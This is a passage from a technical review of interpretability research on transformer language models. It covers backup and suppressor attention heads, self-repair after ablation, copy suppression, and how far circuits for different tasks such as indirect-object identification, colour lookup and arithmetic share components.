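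Gao and Gao found a single direction in the residual stream that does almost exactly this. Adding it to prompts without repeated labels lowered the sink's score relative to the matching labels by 1.75 to 3.65 in the three heads they report individually. It changed the preference for matching over non-matching labels by about a seventh as much. Part of the signal comes from sixteen duplicate-token heads in early layers, the same type of head that detects the repeated name in the indirect-object circuit. Ablating these sixteen heads removed about half of the difference between prompts with and without repeated labels, and Gao and Gao don't know where the other half comes from.

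The switch also varies between models. With four labels and no repeats, Qwen3-4B still answered with one of the labels on 10% of prompts, and Llama-3.2-3B did so on 67%. When Gao and Gao trained a small transformer from scratch on the task, it developed the circuit for reading labels whether or not training penalised reading them at the wrong time, but it developed the switch only with that penalty.

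## Circuits that suppress or stand in for one another

A switch changes how much effect another circuit has. Suppression and backup also make circuits depend on one another, but no separate condition selects which circuit has an effect. In suppression, one component lowers a score that another has raised. In backup, a component does more of a job when the component that normally does it is missing. Removing one component can therefore change what the others write, so the drop in the output doesn't measure that component's original contribution.

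### Direct effect and total effect

Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of the right answer. When a researcher removes it, a later backup head starts to add 2, so the logit falls by only 1. The head's direct effect is 3, the amount it adds itself, and its total effect is 1, the change in the logit after later components have responded. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, took these terms from the study of causation. They measure a direct effect by changing one component's output while holding all the others at their original values, and a total effect by letting everything downstream recompute, as in an ordinary ablation.

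A suppressor can produce the same two numbers. Suppose the first head again adds 3, and a later component responds by subtracting 2, leaving a net output of 1. Removing the first head also stops the subtraction, so the output falls to 0.

| Components in place | Output with a backup | Output with a suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 1 |
| First head only | 3 | 3 |
| Second component only | 2 | 0 |
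| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction term | −2 | −2 |

The first head has a direct effect of 3 and a total effect of 1 in both columns, and the interaction terms are equal too. To tell the cases apart, the researcher has to remove the second component from the intact network. This changes nothing if the component is a backup, and raises the output by 2 if it is a suppressor.

Ranking components by single ablations therefore puts them in the wrong order. A different head that adds 1.5, and whose loss nothing downstream responds to, would rank above the head that adds 3. The backup would rank last with a score of 0, although removing it together with the first head causes a drop of 3. McGrath and colleagues expected total effects to be at least as large as direct effects, because an ablation can also disrupt components that depend on the ablated one. Instead, they found that total effects were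 smaller for most layers and prompts in a 7-billion-parameter language model built like DeepMind's Chinchilla.

### Negative heads and copy suppression

The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small contains two attention heads called negative name movers. Like the name movers, they attend to names, but they lower the logits of those names. Wang and colleagues guessed that this helps the model avoid confident mistakes, which greatly increase the training loss.

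*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what one of these heads does on ordinary text. When earlier components predict a token that has already appeared, the head's query matches that token, so the head attends back to where it appeared, and its output lowers the token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier components predict "love", and the head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war". In the indirect-object task, the name movers predict "Mary", so the same process lowers the logit of the right answer.

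The head's weights support this account. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. For 95.7%, a query representing a prediction of the token matches that token better than any other. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. They could not predict how strongly the head would act in a given context.

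The head does one job across nearly all text, as a subroutine should. But that job is to respond to other components' predictions, so the size of the head's contribution depends on those predictions.

In some newer models, whole layers oppose each other. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2. If two vectors have equal length, the second then cancels a fifth of the first. Layers further apart showed no such opposition on average, and neither did GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models.

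The pattern was absent early in training and developed during pretraining. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. They suggest that each layer produces candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. Whatever the purpose, these models suppress their own intermediate results in ordinary use, without any ablation.

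### A stored fact against the prompt

Circuits can also oppose each other without either responding to the other. If a prompt states that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and then asks which city it is in, recalling the stored fact favours "Paris", while copying from the prompt favours "Rome". Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) traced such conflicts in *Competition of Mechanisms* by examining which logits the components promote and by modifying attention. They found attention positions that effectively control the strength of certain mechanisms.

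In a simple version, recall adds 4 to the logit of "Paris" and copying adds 5 to the logit of "Rome". The contributions add, so each circuit's direct and total effects are equal. If an experimenter records only the model's answer, removing recall appears to change nothing, because "Rome" was already ahead. Halving copying's contribution changes the answer to "Paris". Recall then appears important, because removing it would change the answer back to "Rome", but it still adds 4 as before.

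*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main findings on GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B. Attention blocks again had the most influence on the competition between recall and copying, and particular heads specialised in handling the competing information. The heads in Llama 3.1 8B were much less specialised, so whole heads may be too coarse a unit for separating the two mechanisms in that model.

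### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated their path patching on the damaged model and selected the eight heads with the largest direct influence. In the intact model, four of these backup name movers behave much like name movers, two attend to both names equally and copy both, and the other two favour the subject. The backups are therefore a mixed group of heads rather than a spare copy of one subroutine.

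Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this handover in more detail in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In their setup, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. With the name movers removed, holding the backups at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by another 0.57. Removing both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate removals combined.

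Gong and colleagues also tested how well different rankings separate the eight backups from the other heads. When they ranked heads by the effect of ablating each one alone, a backup outranked another head about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking heads by how much that effect grew after the name movers were removed raised the figure to 94%. The figure was only 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

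This method requires already knowing the primary circuit, and it works less well elsewhere. In twelve tests covering four types of head, its ranking agreed to some degree with the measured repair in eleven, but the agreement averaged only 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings.

McGrath and colleagues found a similar response, which they called the Hydra effect, to the loss of whole layers. Using 1,209 prompts about facts, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts. In their examples, removing an attention layer this way made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer and left the other attention layers almost unchanged.

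Late MLP layers, which normally suppressed the logit of the model's top answer, also suppressed it less once the attention layer promoting that answer was removed. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from the MLPs.

Both processes also occur in the indirect-object circuit. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the repair by later heads to the two negative heads, which have less to suppress when the name movers' output is gone. That output also reduces the backup heads' attention to the name, so without it the backups attend to the name more and copy it.

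### Repair by rescaling

Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended this work to single heads and ordinary text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. In the opening example, this is −1 − (−3) = 2. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the direct effect lost, so the ablation improved the prediction.

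Some of this repair needs no response from any head or MLP. Before the model computes its logits, layer normalisation divides the residual stream's vector by a factor S, which is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream shortens the vector and reduces S to S′, which magnifies everything that remains. If no other component responds, the change in the logit is

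Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE,

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.30 and the lost contribution costs 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. A 2% change in scale has repaired more than half the damage, because it acts on the whole logit.

Rushing and Nanda estimated that in many layers, rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They considered this estimate rough because the ratio was often extreme and they had to limit it to between 0% and 100%.

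Later attention heads and MLP layers supplied the rest of the repair. Within the MLP layers, a few neurons often accounted for much of it. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Many of these neurons had been suppressing the correct token and suppressed it less after the ablation. The neurons involved differed between prompts, so they did not form a fixed repair circuit.

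### Repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated these sources of repair exactly. If D is the direct contribution that an ablation removes, the loss that reaches the output is

H = D − R − B − N.

R is the reduction in copy suppression, B is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and N is the effect of normalisation. This analysis was applied to the indirect-object task in six Pythia models, which were trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, heads that retrieve the right name were removed until the deficit was about 0.8 logits.

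| Model | Deficit D | Suppression released R | Backup B | Normalisation N | Remaining loss H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

(Rounding accounts for small differences in the sums.)

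The three smallest models restored slightly more than the whole deficit. The 410M model did this mainly through released suppression, and the next two sizes did it through backup. The three largest models restored less than half the deficit. An explanation of self-repair in one model may therefore not hold for the next size up, even when both are trained on the same data.

The small backup figure for the 12B model understates the response of some heads. Gupta and colleagues selected 34 heads that accounted for most of the positive change and held them at their original outputs. The loss rose from 0.58 to 0.88, although the net response of all the remaining heads was only 0.07. Other heads may have been pushing the answer down at the same time, but the researchers have not tested this.

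When Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of the retrieval heads to 4 bits in OPT, an older model family, the share of the resulting damage that reached the output also rose with model size, from 41% to 98%. The trend holds in more than one family, but the prompts all follow templates and the tests don't cover the largest current models.

### Why an ablation sets off repair

Self-repair could be an artefact of feeding a network activations that don't occur in practice. Rescaling supports this explanation, especially with zero ablation, which Rushing and Nanda found changes the vector's length the most. But in the Pythia models, normalisation accounted for at most 0.12 logits. And when Gong and colleagues fixed the normalisation factors at their original values, their method found the backups more reliably, scoring 98% instead of 94%. Rescaling therefore can't explain the specific response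 to losing the name movers.

An ablation can also distort the measurement by reversing a signal it was meant to remove. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places each ablation on a scale, λ. At λ = 1, a neuron has its normal activation. At λ = −1, it has its activation from a matching prompt with the opposite answer, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one. The midpoint is 4, and each step of 1 in λ changes the activation by 1, so setting the activation to zero gives λ = −4. This reverses the signal and makes it four times as strong.

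Ahmad and colleagues varied λ in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters while the models judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the preference for the right verdict. They changed these core neurons and measured the contribution of later neurons and other directions in the weights. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, the contribution roughly followed a straight line,

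E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" and γ are constants for each later component. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the component contributes −2 in the intact model, 1 when the signal is neutral and 4 when it is reversed. It changes from opposing the verdict to supporting it without switching on at any point.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted to the results at three values of λ also predicted the results in between fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair comes from counterweights that are already active before any ablation. In their tests, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response, which need not contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%. Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text, which tends to shorten the residual stream's vector, while using its output on a closely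 matching prompt may not.

The straight lines are good evidence against backups that start up only after a failure, but weaker evidence that all self-repair is released suppression. Ahmad and colleagues call any component with a negative slope a counterweight, including one that helps a little in the intact model and more when the signal weakens. The backup name movers, whose contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, fit that description though they never opposed the answer. All seven heads that followed the law in the indirect-object circuit had negative slopes, but the slope alone doesn't show which of them were suppressors.

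Released suppression has a clear reason to exist, because copy suppression improves predictions on ordinary text and training would favour it even if no component ever failed. McDougall and colleagues found that removing the negative head's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident. This fits the hedging explanation, although they note that better calibration could be a side effect of suppressing naive copying. Released suppression can't fully explain self-repair, however, because it contributed nothing in the 1B and 1.4B Pythia models, which repaired all of the damage.

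Those models must have had some real redundancy, but it didn't necessarily develop to protect against damage. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables units and so rewards a network for working without them. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary. They conjectured that training might occasionally break components by itself, with the same effect.

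Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest a simpler explanation, which is that many heads can do the same job, and the earliest one to detect the need for it usually does it. On general text, the backup name movers sometimes move names without any ablation. They also start moving names in the indirect-object task when given the input that normally goes to the earlier name movers. If each layer works on whatever error remains in the prediction, a later head will take over a job that an earlier head leaves undone. Previous-token and induction heads are exceptions, since other heads do not seem to compensate for their loss. The account still explains how a network could have working backups even if training never rewarded it for surviving damage.

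## Components shared between circuits for different tasks

The backup name movers sometimes move names in ordinary text, so they can't belong to the indirect-object circuit alone. Sharing alone is compatible with the subroutine picture, because different tasks may require the same operation. The picture fails if two tasks use one component for unrelated purposes, or if every circuit consists mostly of parts that every task needs. To tell these cases apart, researchers find circuits for several tasks in one model and compare them.

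### Copying a name and copying a colour

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared the indirect-object circuit with the circuit for Coloured Objects, a task that looks quite different. Each Coloured Objects prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 small does badly at this task, so they used the larger GPT-2 medium, after confirming that it also has the indirect-object circuit.

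The circuits for the indirect-object task and the colour task share 25 (78%) of the 32 heads that belong to either. Both begin with duplicate-token and induction heads, which respond to the repeated name in the indirect-object task and to the object in the question in the colour task. Both end with mover heads, which copy one of the candidate answers. The circuits differ in the middle. In the indirect-object task, three inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, and a negative mover head directly lowers that name's logit. In the colour task, three "content gatherer" heads collect information about the object named in the question and steer the mover heads towards its colour. When Merullo and colleagues blocked these three heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what a random choice among three colours would give.

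An overlap doesn't show that the shared heads work as a unit, so Merullo and colleagues also tried to repair one circuit with parts of the other. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over both right and wrong colours. When the researchers forced these heads and the negative mover to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and no answer that had been right became wrong.

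Part of this result is unsurprising, because the negative mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, and the experimenters had to know the right answer to direct its attention to the wrong ones. The effect of the inhibition heads is more informative, because they work mainly through other heads. Changing them alone raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the indirect-object circuit. A group of heads identified in one task can therefore perform the same function in another when given suitable input.

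The effects of the two changes are also nearly additive in the log-odds of a correct answer. Changing the negative mover alone raised accuracy to 78.1%, which is a log-odds of 1.27. The log-odds are −0.02 with neither change, 1.48 with only the other change, and 2.70 with both. Adding the separate effects predicts 2.77 with both, so the interaction term is −0.07.

Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model can't use its inhibition heads properly because the information about which object matters arrives too late. The content gatherers are mainly in layers 11 and 12, and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13. Two-hop recall may fail for a similar reason.

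### How much overlap to expect

An overlap of 78% is hard to interpret without knowing how much circuits for unrelated tasks overlap. Merullo and colleagues traced two more circuits in GPT-2 medium. One completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and the other names a country's capital. The indirect-object circuit contains 3 of the 18 components in the year circuit and 4 of the 16 in the capital circuit.

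These figures understate the sharing. At least half of the components in the two new circuits are MLP blocks. The indirect-object and colour circuits contain only heads, because the researchers left the MLP blocks running when they searched for those circuits. If only heads are counted, the indirect-object circuit contains 3 of the 9 in one new circuit, 4 of the 7 in the other, and 25 of the 28 in the colour circuit. The two copying tasks still share far more than the others, but the gap is narrower than the published percentages suggest.

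Shared heads also became rarer in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect in each copying task. The tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But five of the ten indirect-object heads in GPT-2 XL behaved the same way in both tasks, four as mover heads and one as a negative mover head. Two tasks can therefore use the same algorithm even if their most important components differ.

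Most later studies measure overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either. The 25 heads out of 32 are an example. IoU can make sharing look small, since two circuits of equal size that share half their units score only 0.33. It also depends on circuit size. If two circuits each contain a randomly chosen fraction p of the network, their expected IoU is about

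p / (2 − p).

Two circuits of equal size chosen at random would have an expected intersection over union of about 0.01 if each made up 2% of the network, 0.05 at 10% and 0.14 at 25%. The same score can therefore be far above chance in one study and below chance in another with larger circuits.

### String operations with common parts

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, chose tasks that ought to overlap. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten string operations, including copying a string, reversing it, repeating it and joining it to another. For each operation, they learned a mask that keeps as few activations as possible while matching the full model's output. Training gradually pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1. In transformers compiled from hand-written programs, the method recovered every neuron in the known circuits.

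Circuits for similar operations overlapped notably. The circuits for repeating a string, repeating its last symbol and swapping its first and last symbols could all copy a string accurately, which makes sense because each operation involves copying. Mondorf and colleagues also combined circuits using set operations, such as taking every unit in either of two circuits. Some of the resulting subnetworks explained the model's behaviour on operations that neither original circuit covered.

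A circuit can score well when tested on the wrong operation, because many of the operations produce mostly the same symbols. Mondorf and colleagues therefore also scored only the positions where the two operations' correct outputs differ. When they tested a circuit on a new operation, they held the rest of the network at its average activations from the circuit's original operation. Those averages may still give the circuit information about which operation to perform.

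Their schedule for sharpening the masks came from Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), who looked for subnetworks that each handle one part of a larger task. *Break It Down* reported that trained networks often contain such subnetworks, and that removing one can leave the others working.

### Six tasks in five models

The first of these comparisons used similar tasks. Li and Subramani used six mostly unrelated tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and two sets of school science questions, one easy and one hard. They tested five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters.

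For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked the components by importance and took the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of the example circuits. Reuse, their measure of consistency, is the average share of an example's circuit that the task's circuit covers. They then set the task circuit's activations to zero and measured how much accuracy fell on every task.

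They repeated this with individual MLP neurons as the units. Each model has between about 229,000 and 350,000 of these neurons. They also ranked the units in two ways, with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the ordinary gradient with a signal designed to conserve credit as it passes back through the layers. The specificity gap in the table is how much more a task's performance drops, in percentage points, when its own circuit is removed than when other tasks' circuits are removed.

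| Units | Ranking method | Median reuse | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Heads and MLP blocks recur from one example to the next, but removing one task's set harms the other tasks about as much as that task. Neurons recur less, but removing one task's set harms that task more than the others. Overlap between circuits explains much of this difference. With EAP-IG, the component circuits of two different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56, about ten times chance. Neuron circuits of different tasks shared almost nothing, except for the two sets of science questions.

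MLP blocks account for a large part of the overlap. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 attention heads, but its EAP-IG circuits consist almost entirely of MLP blocks. In the Gemma models, the circuits for Boolean logic and the indirect-object task were identical. Removing such a circuit switches off most of the model's MLP blocks, which would harm performance on nearly any task.

This also weakens the comparison with random sets of equal size, which Li and Subramani drew from outside the circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit contains all 28 MLP blocks, so the random set can't contain any. The comparison therefore can't distinguish the importance of this circuit from that of MLP blocks in general. The specificity gap doesn't have this problem, because it compares task circuits with one another.

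Addition was an exception to the general lack of specificity. Li and Subramani divided each pair of component circuits into a shared part and two exclusive parts, counting only components that recurred in every example. Removing the shared part did the most damage to every task except addition, which depended more on its exclusive components. Removing those eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. Whole components can therefore be fairly specific to a task, although this is not apparent from the average gap of 0.7 points.

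The two ranking methods, EAP-IG and RelP, also selected largely different components for the same task. Their circuits had an average IoU of only 0.23, less than half the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks, so changing the method made more difference than changing the task. Both methods led to the same contrast between components and neurons, but the list of components that two tasks share depends heavily on the ranking method.

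### Why small units vary between examples

Low reuse could mean that neuron circuits are mostly noise, or that different examples need different units. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used a lookup feature for 6 plus 9, and it would need a different one to add 41 and 22. A mechanism that looks up many items uses different units depending on the item, even if it works the same way every time.

Li and Subramani repeated their tests on Gemma 2 2B using features from sparse autoencoders as the units. Reuse averaged 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and was at least 91% on every task for heads and MLP blocks. Switching from neurons to features raised reuse most for addition, from 4% to 41%. Features were about as specific as neurons, with gaps of 28.3% of baseline accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. The average task circuit contained 226 features, compared with 2,242 neurons.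 Autoencoders with four times as many features did not make the circuits more consistent.

In the indirect-object task, keeping only the features that recur across examples discards the part of the circuit that produces the answer. The task circuit contained 256 recurring features, and removing them all left the model's accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top features instead lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making that name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name change from sentence to sentence.

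The neuron circuit for the same task also made no difference to accuracy. A further possible reason in this case is that the neuron circuits contain no attention heads, which perform most of the known computation in the indirect-object task.

### What all six circuits shared in one model

In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG task circuits contained the same 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. Li and Subramani examined the heads' attention on 16 prompts from each task. One head puts 76% of its attention on the beginning-of-text marker, so it mostly acts as an attention sink. Another puts 74% on the body of the prompt, more than almost any other head in the model. It focuses on the words that matter most, with 34% of its attention on the digits in the addition task and 47% on the names in the indirect-object task. The third splits most of its attention between the marker and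 the body.

The second head may perform one general job, such as collecting the items that a question is about. Attention patterns alone can't confirm this, because they show where a head reads from but not what it passes on. The 14 MLP blocks are harder to interpret because each has thousands of neurons, and two tasks could both depend on a block without using any of the same neurons.

### Language, reasoning and arithmetic

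*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) looked for separation between broad kinds of ability. The idea came from neuroscience, where some researchers argue that the brain handles language separately from reasoning. The study compared five "formal" tasks, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, with five "functional" ones, such as recalling a capital or keeping track of which object is in which box. It used five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each circuit was the smallest set of top-ranked edges that restored at least 85% of the model's performance, and the circuits contained between 0.7% and 3% of all edges on average.

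The median intersection over union (IoU) between the circuits for two tasks was 0.11. This is well above chance for circuits of this size, but two circuits of equal size with that score share only a fifth of their edges. Formal tasks overlapped slightly more with one another (0.15) than with functional tasks (0.11). The clearest groups of overlapping tasks were much narrower than "language". Naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country had an IoU of 0.43. The indirect-object, coloured-objects and box-tracking tasks averaged 0.27, which extends Merullo and colleagues' finding to newer models.

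Every circuit contained every MLP block, and most of the edges common to all circuits ran from one MLP block to another. Hanna and colleagues call this the MLP backbone. Excluding it shrank the circuits by at least half but lowered the median IoU only from 0.11 to 0.10. General-purpose connections therefore can't explain all of the remaining overlap.

They also measured cross-task faithfulness by keeping one task's circuit, replacing everything else with corrupted activations, and testing the model on a different task. A score of 1 means full performance and 0 means no better than on corrupted input. The median was 0.11 between two formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional ones, but only 0.01 and 0.05 between a formal and a functional task, depending on which kind of task supplied the circuit. When they grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks clustered together.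 The scores within each kind are very low, so the grouping doesn't mean that one formal circuit can replace another.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, used the same measures for a more controlled comparison. They gave five models the same arithmetic expressions in digits or in words, and asked for either the result or a conversion from one form to the other. The circuits for calculating from digits and from words resembled each other, as did the circuits for converting in each direction. The circuits for calculating and converting the same expression were less similar, so a circuit seems to depend more on the task than on whether the expression is written in digits or words.

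The table shows part of their results for Qwen3-8B, with circuits of the top 2.5% of edges. Each row is a circuit, and each column is a task they tested it on. A hypernym is a more general word, such as "flower" for "rose". A score above 1 means the circuit did better than the full model.

| Circuit found for | Calculation in digits | Calculation in words | Verb agreement | Pronoun agreement | Hypernyms |
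|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Calculation in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.13 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Pronoun agreement | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Hypernyms | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

Kisako and colleagues conclude that linguistic and arithmetic circuits are largely separate. The first two rows support this, because the calculation circuits recover almost nothing of the language tasks. The separation is weaker in the other direction, since the language circuits score 0.23 to 0.29 on calculation in digits and the task's own circuit scores only 0.60. Three of the other four models show a similar asymmetry, but in Gemma 2 2B the language circuits recover little of arithmetic. The hypernym circuit does better at calculation than at either kind of agreement, which is hard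 to reconcile with a single language module.

Some transfer may result from scoring only the first token of each answer. When Kisako and colleagues scored whole answers on the task of identifying which part of an expression to calculate first, most of the language circuits scored lower, but the scores for calculation in words changed little.

Kisako and colleagues tested whether models use the same circuit for grammar in arithmetic and in sentences. One task was to find the first step in an expression such as 6 + 2 * 5, and the other was to find the head word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence. Both require some grasp of how the parts are grouped. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for expressions scored 0.57 on expressions but 0.14 on sentences, and the circuit for sentences scored 0.69 on sentences but 0.18 on expressions. The model therefore seems to handle the two kinds of structure mostly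 with different circuits.

### Which findings conflict

The same network can have both Li and Subramani's component circuits and a separation between language and arithmetic, although the two results appear to contradict each other. For example, an MLP block M could feed two heads, A and B, with task 1 needing M and A, and task 2 needing M and B.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Components in common | 1 of 3 |
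| Edges in common, counting those from the input and to the output | 1 of 5 |
| Removing task 1's circuit | Both tasks fail |
| Keeping only task 1's circuit | Task 1 works and task 2 fails |

Removing a circuit shows whether two tasks share an indispensable part, while keeping only that circuit shows whether it contains all the parts the other task needs. In the example, the circuits aren't specific by the first test but are fully separate by the second. Circuits also look more distinct when compared by their edges than by their components. The MLP blocks that lead to poor specificity in Li and Subramani's study are also present in all of Hanna and colleagues' circuits, but their connections to other components differ partly between tasks.

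The results for neurons aren't directly comparable either. Li and Subramani use "neurons" to mean the hidden units inside MLP blocks, while Mondorf and colleagues and Hanna and colleagues use it to mean individual entries in the vectors that heads and MLP blocks output. A circuit that is highly specific in one set of units might not be highly specific in the other.

Researchers disagree about which kinds of tasks share circuit components. Kisako and colleagues attribute most of the similarity between circuits to the tasks' broad domain, linguistic or arithmetic. Hanna and colleagues used the same ranking method and found that circuits for formal language tasks barely overlapped more with each other than with circuits for functional ones. Kisako and colleagues' hypernym results also fit poorly with grouping by domain. On present evidence, narrow families of tasks, such as copying an item from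 the prompt, are a better guide to shared circuits than the distinction between language and reasoning.

Li and Subramani also found heavy overlap between unrelated tasks, which casts doubt on overlap as evidence for a shared algorithm. This objection applies more to Merullo and colleagues' 78% figure than to their conclusion, because their repair experiment changed the inhibition heads and produced the predicted change in the mover heads. Changing a shared but irrelevant component would not have had that effect.

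### Overlap and the side effects of editing

The cause of an overlap matters when someone wants to change one behaviour without affecting others. If two tasks share an algorithm, editing the shared part will affect both, however precise the edit is. In GPT-2 medium, weakening the mover heads should impair the copying of both names and colours. To affect only the colours, an engineer would have to change a part that only the colour task uses, such as the content gatherers.

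Even when a component has a causal effect in two tasks, the tasks may not share the interesting part of the algorithm. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares tasks written in symbols with tasks written in ordinary language and finds that they use some of the same attention heads. Both kinds of task end in a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads might combine evidence in the same way or might only help produce the answer. Comparing tasks that need the same reasoning but different kinds of answer would help distinguish these possibilities.

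An overlap can also consist of general infrastructure, such as attention sinks or MLP layers that prepare words for later processing. Editing these parts may damage many tasks, including untested ones. Comparing the circuit with circuits for unrelated tasks can reveal such parts, and Hanna and colleagues identified the MLP backbone this way. An engineer could then avoid the common parts and edit the rest, provided that the rest affects the behaviour. In Li and Subramani's tests, intervening on the components exclusive to one task often harmed other tasks at least as much as that task, so this strategy would have worked well only for addition.

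A third possibility is that the units are too coarse. One head or MLP block may carry out separate computations for two tasks, partly because of superposition. A finer edit could then avoid the side effects, and the neuron results suggest that it often would. But finer edits still have side effects. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a task's own neuron or feature circuit eliminated all accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of the accuracy on the three multiple-choice tasks. These four tasks still lost 26% to 31% of their accuracy when another task's circuit was removed. An edit limited to the neurons that recur across examples may also miss neurons that a particular prompt uses, so the behaviour could survive on some inputs.

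Several of these explanations can apply to the same pair of circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks share 17 components. Among these, the attention sink looks like infrastructure, the head that attends to digits and names may perform a step the tasks share, and the MLP blocks could be doing many different things.

Li and Subramani relate their findings to methods that edit a stored fact by changing particular weight matrices, which other tasks may also depend on. They cite earlier evidence that such edits can affect unrelated outputs, and that finding where a model's behaviour originates doesn't straightforwardly show where to edit. Their results apply less directly to interventions on a single direction in activation space, because two tasks can use the same component through different directions.

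## Many circuits stored in the same weights

If two tasks can use one component through different directions, the same component might serve many tasks. In theory, a network can hold more circuits than it has neurons. Proofs of this give explicit designs, which show where the separation between circuits comes from and when it fails. Every neuron belongs to several circuits, but each circuit still works as long as few of them run at once. Such circuits would be logically separate, but a researcher could not delete the neurons of one without damaging others. It is much less certain how closely trained networks resemble these designs.

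### Features that overlap

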